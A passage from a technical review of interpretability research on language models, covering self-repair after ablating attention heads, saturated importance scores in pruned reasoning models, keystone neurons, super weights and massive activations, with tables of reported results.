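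In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how large the gap can be in the name circuit. They zeroed the three name movers at the correct point, before the output projection, and recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin.

| Heads | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
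| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model's margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

Ablating the name movers reduced the margin by only 0.28, or 11%, although their direct contribution was nine times as large. Removing one of the backups also does little while the name movers are working. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. A ranking based on single ablations would therefore underrate both groups.

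The other 133 heads, shown in the table's third row, contributed slightly more to the recovery than the backups did. Their combined effect was against the right name before the ablation and in favor of it afterwards. These heads include the two negative name movers.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Gong and colleagues turned this observation into a method for finding backups. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of primary heads, here the three name movers, and scores every other head $u$ by how much its ablation effect grows once $S$ is gone:

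$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ already absent}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ present}) .$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. For each prompt, it is the variance of the logit changes across all tokens, weighted by each token's original probability. The score can be computed without knowing which name is correct.

They also prove that scores computed one unit at a time on the intact model can miss a backup completely. Suppose the output is $q + (1-q)\,b$, where $q$ is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are absent, so the whole output comes from $b$ once they are removed. While $q = 1$, removing $b$ or changing it slightly does not affect the output, so its ablation and gradient scores are both zero, as they would be for a unit that does nothing.

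Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
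| Growth in the ablation effect | 0.941 |

The top eight heads by growth included four of the eight backups. The result also depended on which heads were removed first. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and overall change to the output. Removing those sets first gave an average score of only 0.40. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, the score for single ablation rose to 0.753 and the score for growth to 0.974, so the backups had seemed invisible partly because head outputs were replaced with zero.

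To check that the backups repair the damage, the researchers removed the name movers and fixed the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Fixing the top eight heads by growth instead lowered it by 0.90, and fixing random sets of heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Growth was positively correlated with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, which covered four kinds of head, but the correlation averaged only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used the method to add heads to incomplete circuits in eight other models. The added heads did better than random ones in all eight models, but did better than a stronger control, other heads with the same role, in only five.

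### Compensation as a fixed response

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair comes from components that always respond to another component's signal by the same fixed rule. Ablation weakens that signal, so their response changes without any dormant backup components becoming active.

Testing this requires partial removals as well as complete ones. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that strongly affected the verdict. If $m$ is the average of a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the present one, they set the neuron to

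$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta .$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the neuron has its normal value. At $\lambda = 0$, it is halfway between the two statements and says nothing about which is true, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value for the opposite statement. They call $\lambda$ the dose. At each dose they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

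$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component, which they call a counterweight, contributes more as the core's signal weakens. One neuron in Google's Gemma 2 model had an intercept of −0.33 for true statements and a slope of −0.73. According to the fitted line, it lowered the verdict's margin by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 with the core's signal removed, and raised the margin by 0.40 with the signal inverted. In an ordinary ablation, the neuron would appear to add 0.73 back to the margin, although it was only opposing the verdict less strongly.

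Of 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the doses in between, depending on the model, so the responses were gradual but not necessarily linear. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error at those in-between doses. Ahmad and colleagues selected the components for having weights that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity.

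Replacing an activation with a value $v$ amounts to a dose of $2(m - v)/\Delta$, which varies between prompt pairs. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of two name movers gave a typical dose near 0, as intended. But the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9), compared with 8% for head 9.9. The same ablation method can thus disturb one head much more than another, and their importance scores are then not comparable.

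Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the name circuit, with heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the fitted rule, all as counterweights. Head 10.7 had the largest slope, −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13. Earlier work had found that head 10.7, a negative name mover, suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Its slope was more than twice the combined slopes of the seven heads that Ahmad and colleagues label as backups, though adding slopes gives only a rough comparison because heads also affect one another.

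### What would decide between the two accounts

The results conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Gong and colleagues also reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, and the size of the backups' output rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. A spare head that switched on at some threshold would not respond so evenly, so their own data favour the gradual response that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

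However, the term "counterweight" means only that a head's slope is negative. A head also has a negative slope if it supports the right name weakly in the intact model and more strongly without the name movers. The backups fit this description as a group, since they contributed +0.57 to the margin before any ablation, whereas head 10.7 opposed the right name all along.

The two studies disagree more sharply about head 10.6. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover, head 10.0, in place, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because head 10.0 is in the same layer as 10.6 and cannot feed into it. The difference more likely comes from the intervention (zeroing versus a graded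 swap) or the measure, since Ahmad and colleagues counted a head's effects through later layers as well as its direct contribution. Running both interventions with both measures on the same prompts would show which is responsible.

To measure how much of the recovery each kind of head provides, one could remove the three name movers and hold other heads at their original outputs, first the eight backups, then the two negative name movers, then all ten. The recovery would depend mainly on whichever of the two groups lowered the margin more when held fixed. Gong and colleagues have tested the backups this way, and the margin fell by 0.57. The table of direct contributions suggests that holding the negative name movers fixed could lower it by a similar amount, because slightly more than half of the recovery came from the 133 heads that are neither name movers nor backups.

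The answer affects what a small ablation effect implies about efficiency. If backups provide most of the recovery, GPT-2 small has more heads able to copy the name than it needs, and a count of the heads that matter should include the backups. If counterweights provide most of it, the name movers have no substitutes, and much of their output only offsets the opposing output of later heads. That resembles the cancelling connections in the Space Invaders network, although the opposing output would not be wasted if it protects the model from confident mistakes, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

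## One attention head with nearly all the importance

In GPT-2's name circuit, importance is spread over a couple of dozen heads. Mishra measured far more concentrated importance in two small language models that solve grade-school math problems. One head in each model held nearly all the importance, 97% of the total in the first and 99.6% in the second. However, removing 40 of the heads that shared the remaining 3% made the first model get almost every problem wrong.

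### What the scores measured

Mishra studied four models from the Qwen2.5 family, two with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. At each size, one model was distilled, meaning its developers had trained it on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The other was an ordinary instruction-following model. All four write out their reasoning before giving a final answer.

Mishra scored each head by the rise in loss under mean ablation. The researcher has to choose which tokens to compute the loss on, and this choice is called the scoring target. Mishra compared three targets:

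- the final answer, with the written reasoning still in the text
- the reasoning itself
- the final answer, with the reasoning deleted.

The extreme concentration appeared with the final answer as the target and the reasoning still in the text.

| Model | Loss on answer tokens | Rise in loss when the reasoning is deleted | Top head's share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 0.00065 | 1.65 | 96.9% | 0.987 |
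| Ordinary, 1.5B | 0.00020 | 1.54 | 26.0% | 0.916 |
| Distilled, 7B | 0.00009 | 1.46 | 99.6% | 0.997 |
| Ordinary, 7B | 0.00362 | 1.24 | 59.8% | 0.843 |

A loss of 0.00065 means that the model gave the correct answer tokens a typical probability of 99.9%. The probability can be this high because the reasoning usually ends by stating the answer, which the model then only has to copy. Without the reasoning, the typical probability fell to about 19%. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three distilled models, including these two, and also found that the answer depends on the reasoning text. Answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning, and changing the activations at key reasoning tokens could flip the answer.

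The two measures of concentration rank the ordinary models differently. The 1.5B model has the higher Gini coefficient, but its top head has less than half the share of the 7B model's top head.

### How a near-zero loss exaggerates concentration

When the model gives the correct answer a probability near 1, removing a moderately useful head leaves that probability near 1, so the loss barely rises. A head gets a sizeable score only if removing it lowers the probability substantially. Heimersheim and Nanda call this problem saturation, and prefer to measure effects on the difference between two answers' logits.

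An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the model chooses between two answers and the correct one leads by a margin of $m$ logits, so the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Removing one large head lowers the margin by 10, and removing any one of nine small heads lowers it by 2.

| Margin before removal | Rise in loss, large head | Rise in loss, each small head | Large head's share of the total |
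|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (almost certain) | 1.313 | 0.0008 | 99.5% |
| 1 (uncertain) | 8.687 | 1.000 | 49% |

The large head's share is 36% when measured in logits. With the saturated loss, it scores about 1,700 times as high as each small head, although its effect on the margin is only five times as large. In Mishra's distilled models, the top head scored 113 times as high as the runner-up at 1.5B and 6,539 times as high at 7B. Saturation can therefore produce ratios of that size even when many other heads contribute.

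### Pruning by each ranking

Mishra next removed the lowest-scoring heads and tested the models on about 500 new problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For each model, Mishra removed as many heads as it took to halve accuracy under the ranking based on reasoning tokens. The table shows how many more points of accuracy the model lost when the same number of heads was removed using the ranking based on answer tokens. Each run scored the heads on a new sample of worked solutions.

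| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before pruning | Extra points lost | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 63.0% | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
| Ordinary, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 74.0% | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| Distilled, 7B | 118 of 784 | 71.2% | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Ordinary, 7B | 118 of 784 | 91.2% | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

At 1.5B parameters, the answer-token ranking did worse in every run. The 7B results are inconclusive. In the distilled 7B model, the differences across the three runs were −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points.

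Pruning by the better ranking did not produce a compact, accurate model either. Removing 12% of the heads halved the distilled 1.5B model's accuracy, whereas the translation model that Michel and colleagues pruned could lose about 20% of its heads without noticeable harm. A different selection of heads, or some retraining, might allow more pruning.

Saturation doesn't fully explain why the answer-token ranking failed. When Mishra deleted the reasoning before scoring the answer, the loss was no longer close to zero, but the ranking was just as bad. Accuracy was 27.6 points lower than with the reasoning-token ranking in the distilled 1.5B model, and 35.9 points lower in the ordinary one. The larger problem seems to be that heads needed to write the reasoning may contribute little to predicting the answer. Ranking heads by the size of their weights also failed, leaving the distilled 1.5B model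 with 1.2% accuracy. A useful further control would be to keep the top head and remove 40 others at random, to test whether the answer-token ranking contains any information about the rest.

All of these rankings but the last have another weakness. Mishra scored heads by mean ablation but pruned them by setting their outputs to zero. If later layers depend on a head's average output, that head could score as unimportant even though pruning it would do damage.

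Mishra checked two published pruning methods and found that neither uses the saturated target. One of them provides separate evidence for using reasoning text. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, removed half the weights from distilled models while trying to preserve each layer's output on sample text. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the 7B model scored 74% when the sample was ordinary web text, 81% when it was problem statements, and 90% when it also included the model's own reasoning. The unpruned model scored 94%. These scores support using reasoning text, but they don't settle Mishra's 7B results because the method does not rank heads.

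One dominant score could mislead an engineer who uses the method in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The method converts head scores into protection factors from 1 to 10 and multiplies the sizes of the weights by these factors before deleting the smallest. If the top head scored 113 times as high as the next, it would get a factor of 10 and every other head a factor below 1.1, so the method would protect one head and prune the others almost entirely by weight size.

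### Accuracy and perplexity

Engineers often check a pruned model by its perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token on a text. Mishra recommends measuring accuracy instead, arguing that perplexity barely changes when pruning damages the model and that, at 7 billion parameters, one measure improves while the other worsens.

Mishra's evidence for this is mixed. In the distilled 1.5B model, the answer-token ranking raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 3.18 nats more than the other ranking did. This made perplexity 24 times higher, so the damage did show in perplexity. In the ordinary 7B model, the answer-token ranking gave better perplexity but 20.5 points lower accuracy, although the interval for the accuracy difference includes zero. In the distilled 7B model, the answer-token ranking was slightly better on both measures.

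Perplexity tracks a compressed model's performance better on some tasks than on others. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Xu (2026) compressed models by simplifying their weight matrices and found that the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on one benchmark to 0.20 on another. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found that perplexity ranked compressed models correctly for classifying financial texts but not for answering numerical questions.

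Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, found one reason for the mismatch in reasoning models. They pruned a distilled 7B model and tested it on problems it had solved before pruning. Raising the pruning level from 50% to 60% of weights increased the share of responses that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. About 41% of the unfinished responses at 60% already contained the right answer, but the model kept generating text, often in repetitive loops. When given the unpruned model's text instead of its own, the pruned model still predicted the stopping point with a probability above 92%. Perplexity is also computed on text supplied to the model, so it can miss failures that develop only when the model generates its own.

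The same failure may explain some of the accuracy loss that Mishra reported. Mishra cut off responses at 1,024 tokens. After pruning by answer tokens, only 56% to 64% of the 1.5B models' responses gave an answer in a recognisable form, compared with over 97% after pruning by the other ranking.

### Neurons below the measurement floor

Mishra also measured neurons in the distilled 1.5B model, which has 250,880 of them in its MLP blocks. Removing one typically changed the loss on reasoning tokens by 0.000024, about a quarter of the smallest effect that Mishra considers distinguishable from numerical error. Mishra set that floor at 0.0001, which is how much the loss changed when the model was perturbed by about as much as rounding would perturb it.

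Mishra scored groups of neurons on each half of the data and compared the two rankings to see how large a group must be for its score to be reproducible.

| Neurons per group | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The correlation stayed above 0.8 with more than 100 neurons. Attention heads are much larger than neurons, so the effect of a single head can be measurable when the effect of a single neuron is not.

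The floor depends partly on the number format. Mishra ran the models in bfloat16, which stores numbers to only two or three significant digits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* used the same format for some of its experiments. When an intervention was repeated with a different batch size and without cached values, the largest change in the result ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits across models. Rerunning Mishra's test with 32-bit numbers would show how much of the disagreement comes from rounding.

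A ranking that is mostly noise can still contain useful information at the top. When Mishra removed the 1% of neurons with the highest estimated importance, the loss rose by 0.70, while removing random groups raised it by at most 0.085. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when asked for long lists. Neuron rankings from different examples of the same prompt had average correlations of only 0.056 and 0.122 in the two models compared. Yet by testing the top candidates directly, the researchers found small edits that reduced the number of looping responses to new prompts from 46 to 12 out of 384 across four models. In one model, the edit removed only three neurons.

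### When individual effects do not add up

Even when a group of 100 neurons had a measurable effect, Mishra could not predict it by adding up the effects of the individual neurons. Those effects summed to a negative number in all 50 groups tested, which suggests that removing a group would lower the loss. But removing the neurons together raised the loss in 45 of the 50 groups. Mishra describes this mismatch as cancellation.

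Cancellation alone would not produce that mismatch, because a sum already includes opposing effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) gives an example with two opposing groups of heads. In one model, removing the first group lowered the score for the correct answer by 0.99 nats, removing the second raised it by 0.21, and removing both lowered it by 0.78, which is exactly the sum of the two separate effects.

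The sum of the individual effects can have the wrong sign only if the neurons interact. Suppose three neurons each add 0.5 to an output that should equal 1, and the loss is the squared error. The output is 1.5, so the loss is 0.25. Removing any one neuron brings the output to 1 and the loss to 0, an effect of −0.25. The three individual effects add up to −0.75, but removing all three neurons brings the output to 0 and the loss to 1, an effect of +0.75. Each neuron looks harmful on its own because the other two already produce the correct output, even though the network needs two of the three.

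Measurement error could also explain Mishra's result. If the 100 individual effects are all differences from one baseline run, any error in that baseline enters their sum 100 times but enters the group's effect only once. An error of 0.00001, a tenth of the measurement floor, would shift the sum by 0.001. That could make the sums negative in every group. Measuring a new baseline each time would test this explanation.

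Effects can also cancel within a single unit. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes units whose direct effect on the output nearly offsets their indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A gradient estimate that overstates the indirect effect by a tenth puts it at −0.99, which lowers the estimated total to 0.01. The paper's method reduces this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

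### Removing the dominant head

Further evidence suggests that the dominant head in the distilled models really matters. Mishra found the same top head in all five samples of scoring data, and it also ranked first when the target was reasoning tokens. In the ordinary 1.5B model, the top head changed between samples. Removing only the dominant head cut accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the distilled 1.5B model, and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the distilled 7B model.

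Mishra nevertheless draws no conclusion from these removals, because there were too few controls. In the 1.5B model, removing any one of three randomly chosen early-layer heads changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In the 7B model, removing two of the three random heads made little difference, but removing the third lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. The dominant head may therefore be one of several early heads that the model cannot do without. Even if one early head in 20 were that important, three random draws would miss all of them 86% of the time.

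*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) found the same difficulty with neurons. A few random sets did far more damage than the rest because they included neurons the model depended on. Mishra proposes comparing the dominant head with 10 to 20 random heads from each range of layers, and checking whether the damaged model still reasons but fails to produce a readable answer. Huang's 1,000 random draws are a stricter standard and required no extra runs, because Huang had already measured every head.

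Larger models also contain influential heads, though the available tests ablate more than one at a time. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K performance by 41%, compared with 6% for five random heads. When the selected heads were mean-ablated instead of zero-ablated, performance still fell by 36%. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that removing 128 of a reasoning model's 1,920 heads did not significantly change its accuracy. The model could still have a single vital head, since a random set of 128 would miss any particular head 93% of the time.

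The pruning experiment shows that the dominant head is far from sufficient. Pruning the distilled 1.5B model by the answer-token ranking left this head and 295 others in place, but accuracy still collapsed. Better controls could still establish that the head is necessary.

### A prediction that failed

Before running the pruning comparison, Mishra registered a prediction that pruning by more concentrated rankings would do more damage. If one head held nearly all the importance, pruning by the ranking would spare that head but remove the others in an almost random order.

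The results did not support this. Across the four models, the rank correlation between the top head's share and the accuracy lost was −0.80, while the predicted correlation was positive. With only four models, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance a third of the time, and two of the four accuracy differences are too uncertain to rank. In the distilled models, the dominant head also came first under both targets, so both rankings protected it. Any difference in accuracy in those models must come from the order of the remaining heads, which the top head's share does not describe.

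The reported shares show that the two highly concentrated models are the distilled ones, one of each size, so concentration cannot be separated from distillation. Mishra instead says it cannot be separated from model size, misidentifying both as the 7B models. A better test would compare models that differ in concentration but have the same size and training, with more runs at 7B. It would also need other tasks and model families, since all the pruning results come from GSM8K and models built on Qwen2.5.

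## Keystone neurons and super weights in language models

Mishra had too few controls to show that the dominant head was indispensable. Better-controlled experiments have come closer to showing this for much smaller parts of language models. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed 90 of the roughly 1.2 million neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model's accuracy fell to zero on all four of their benchmarks. They call the removed neurons keystone neurons. In some other models, deleting a single weight does almost as much damage.

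### Widening the set until the model collapses

Ji and colleagues counted every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in attention heads as well as MLP blocks, so each neuron had thousands of weights. They chose the keystone neurons in two stages.

First, they gave the model four prompts, which tested general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a mathematics problem in Chinese. For each prompt $p$, they averaged the size of neuron $i$'s activation over the $T_p$ tokens of the response:

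$$\bar{a}_i(p) = \frac{1}{T_p}\sum_{t=1}^{T_p} |a_i(p,t)| .$$

For each of the four prompts, the researchers selected the most active neurons in each matrix. Neurons selected on all four prompts became candidates. In the second stage, the researchers set a growing share of the candidates to zero, starting with the most active, until the model collapsed.

The resulting sets ranged from 22 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Five separate groups of prompts produced similar sets, with an average overlap of 74% to 97% of their union, depending on the model. The table shows three of the 19 models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, MATH500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and perplexity is measured on ordinary web text.

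| Model | Neurons removed | MMLU | MATH500 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 11.8 |
| | 90 keystone | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| | 90 random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 82.1% | 94.2% | 15.7 |
| | 126 keystone | 0% | 0% | 19.5 |
| | 126 random | 82.4% | 63.8% | 17.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | None | 47.7% | 81.6% | 69.2 |
| | 563 keystone | 0% | 0% | 521 |
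| | 563 random | 45.8% | 58.6% | 501 |

Ji and colleagues also tried stricter controls. When they removed 90 random neurons from one type of matrix at a time in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 accuracy stayed between 45.0% and 49.8%. Removing the neurons with the largest weights did more harm, lowering MATH500 accuracy to 29.5% in the Llama model and from 74.8% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but neither model collapsed completely. All four of the Llama model's scores fell to zero only after about 144,000 random neurons were removed, 1,600 times as many as the keystone set.

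The keystone neurons are clearly unusual, but none of these controls compares them with equally active neurons. Zeroing very active neurons changes the network's internal values far more than zeroing ordinary ones. A useful further control would remove random sets of neurons with the same total activity.

Ji and colleagues ran two more experiments in which they replaced the keystone neurons' activations instead of zeroing them. In the first, they set each keystone neuron in the Llama model to its mean over a response, or to its value at the first generated token, and accuracy was again zero on every benchmark. In the second, they substituted a random neuron from the same matrix for each keystone neuron, which also caused a total collapse. Perplexity rose to about 3,650, seven times its value after zeroing, so part of the damage probably came from what Li and Janson call spoofing.

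Ji and colleagues conclude from the first experiment that the model depends on the exact activation at each token. They also found that keystone neurons' activations vary little relative to their average, but this variation may still be too large in absolute terms for the average to be a good substitute. For example, if a neuron's activation averages 100 and varies by 5%, it changes by 5, which could exceed an ordinary neuron's entire activation.

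### Lost answers or lost ability

The damaged models scored zero on MMLU, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. The study's MMLU prompts require a final line in a fixed format, so the models most likely stopped producing readable answers. We can't tell from the score whether they had also lost the knowledge.

The doubt is greatest for Qwen3-8B, which predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, with perplexity rising by only 24%. When Ji and colleagues removed about 14,000 random neurons from the Llama model, perplexity rose by 61%, but the model still scored 49.7% on MMLU. In the distilled Qwen model, removing keystone neurons raised perplexity about as much as removing random ones, but only the keystone removal destroyed accuracy. The damaged models may have failed to finish their responses, as Nguyen and colleagues' pruned models often did.

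In 16 of the 19 models, though, removing keystone neurons raised perplexity at least sevenfold, so most models lost more than the ability to follow the answer format. Some of the perplexity figures are hard to trust. For example, removing random neurons from one Gemma model raised its perplexity from 313 to 3,069 on web text but lowered it from 347 to 123 on Wikipedia text.

Random removal also did surprising damage to Qwen3-8B. Removing 126 neurons, or 0.01% of the total, cut its MATH500 accuracy by 30 points but changed its other three scores by less than 2 points. Across the study, random removal lowered MATH500 accuracy by more than 10 points only in Qwen3 models and distilled reasoning models. These models tend to write long solutions, which may be easier to disrupt or more likely to run into a length limit. Publishing the damaged models' raw responses would help settle this, as would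 scoring MMLU by the probability the model gives to each of the four answer letters.

### What selection by collapse leaves open

Removing enough neurons makes any network fail, so a search that widens the set of removed neurons until the model fails will always find such a set. The experiment convincingly shows that this set is far smaller than a random set with the same effect, but it can't show that all 90 neurons matter. If three of them caused the collapse, the other 87 would still be in the set because they ranked higher or because the last step added too many neurons at once.

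Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, used a similar search but also tested smaller subsets. They added random noise to a model's input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and removed them from the top until perplexity had risen tenfold. Removing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough in each of 21 models. In the three largest models they tested on seven benchmarks, every score fell to exactly zero, even on multiple-choice tests, so the question about answer format arises here too.

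In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the critical set had four neurons, and the researchers removed every possible combination of them.

| Neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1.6 million |

The four are necessary as a group, but any one of them is nearly enough to do their shared job. They form a four-input version of the OR gate that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, so a ranking based on removing one at a time would miss the most fragile point in the model.

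### How one weight produces a large constant

Most of Qin and colleagues' critical neurons were in the down projection, the matrix at the end of an MLP block. It turns the block's neuron activations $x_k$ into the numbers $y_j$ that the block adds to the shared channel:

$$y_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\,x_k .$$

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that a single weight in this matrix can be critical. In Llama-7B, setting one such weight to zero raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70% to 35%, roughly chance level. Deleting 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, including some larger than this one, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

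A super weight works by multiplying an activation that is already unusually large. If $w_{j^*k^*}$ is the super weight and $x_{k^*}$ is that activation, their product swamps the rest of the sum:

$$y_{j^*} \approx w_{j^*k^*}\,x_{k^*} .$$

The super weight is usually in an early layer. Later layers add to the shared channel without erasing the large value it produces, so that value persists through most of the model. Yu and colleagues could therefore locate super weights with a single prompt. They looked for a spike in the matrix's inputs, which gives $k^*$, and a spike in its outputs, which gives $j^*$. They found at most six super weights per model.

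The large value was already known. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as any value in the shared channel that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four on a typical input. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. They always occur in the same two positions of the channel, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. That model's super weight writes its output to one of those positions, number 2533.

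When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations to zero, average accuracy fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the activations to their means instead, accuracy was 68.94%. The massive activations thus carry almost no information about the input, although the model depends on them. The same was true of unit $d$ in the earlier four-unit example.

These constants steer attention in later layers, where heads attend mostly to the tokens with massive activations and read nearly the same thing from them on every input, which amounts to adding a constant to the shared channel. Yu and colleagues found that without the super weight, the model assigns more probability to common function words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the massive activation recovered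 only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

Keystone neurons may be partly the same phenomenon as massive activations, since they too are very active and vary little. The results with mean replacement seem to contradict this, but the two studies computed the mean differently. Sun and colleagues replaced a massive activation with its average at the position where it occurs, whereas Ji and colleagues averaged over a whole response. If a neuron's activation is enormous on the first token and ordinary elsewhere, the average over the response is too small for the first token and too large for the others. Repeating the keystone experiment with a separate mean for each position would show whether the neurons carry information or supply a constant.

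### Models without the weak point

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeats the deletion experiment in ten models. In five of them, deleting super weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had identified raised perplexity by a factor of at least 370. In the other five, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, deleting two weights had no measurable effect. The paper concludes that the phenomenon is not universal.

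The evidence for absence is weaker than the evidence for presence, because the researchers deleted the largest weights in those five models, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* by first locating the massive activations. Some of their perplexity results are below.

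| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Three of these models are the same as, or closely related to, models in which Subramanian and colleagues found no effect. The two Llama models do depend on massive activations, so the replication probably deleted the wrong weights. It is also possible that no single weight is critical in them, since Qin and colleagues had to remove four neurons together from the instruction-tuned 1B version. Gemma-2-9B, however, does seem to lack the weak point, as does Gemma-3-12B, even though the latter's massive activations are too large for a common 16-bit number format. Owen and colleagues found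 no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, the successor to a model that collapses without them.

The replication is also relevant to the zeros in the keystone study. Deleting two super weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a set of mostly four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Subramanian and colleagues counted the answer that the model assigned the highest probability as its choice, so it did not have to generate text. OLMo-7B kept most of its ability to recognise right answers even though it could no longer predict text. By the same scoring, however, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B fell to about 25%, which is chance.

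### Training only the critical units

Two studies tested whether a model can be adapted efficiently by training only its few most important units, and they got opposite results.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 10,000 mathematics problems, updating either all the weights or only those of the keystone neurons.

| Model and test | Before | All weights trained | Keystone neurons only |
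|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 31.4% | 51.2% |
| 1B, MATH500 | 23.6% | 25.0% | 29.8% |
| 1B, GSM8K | 29.3% | 45.0% | 50.3% |

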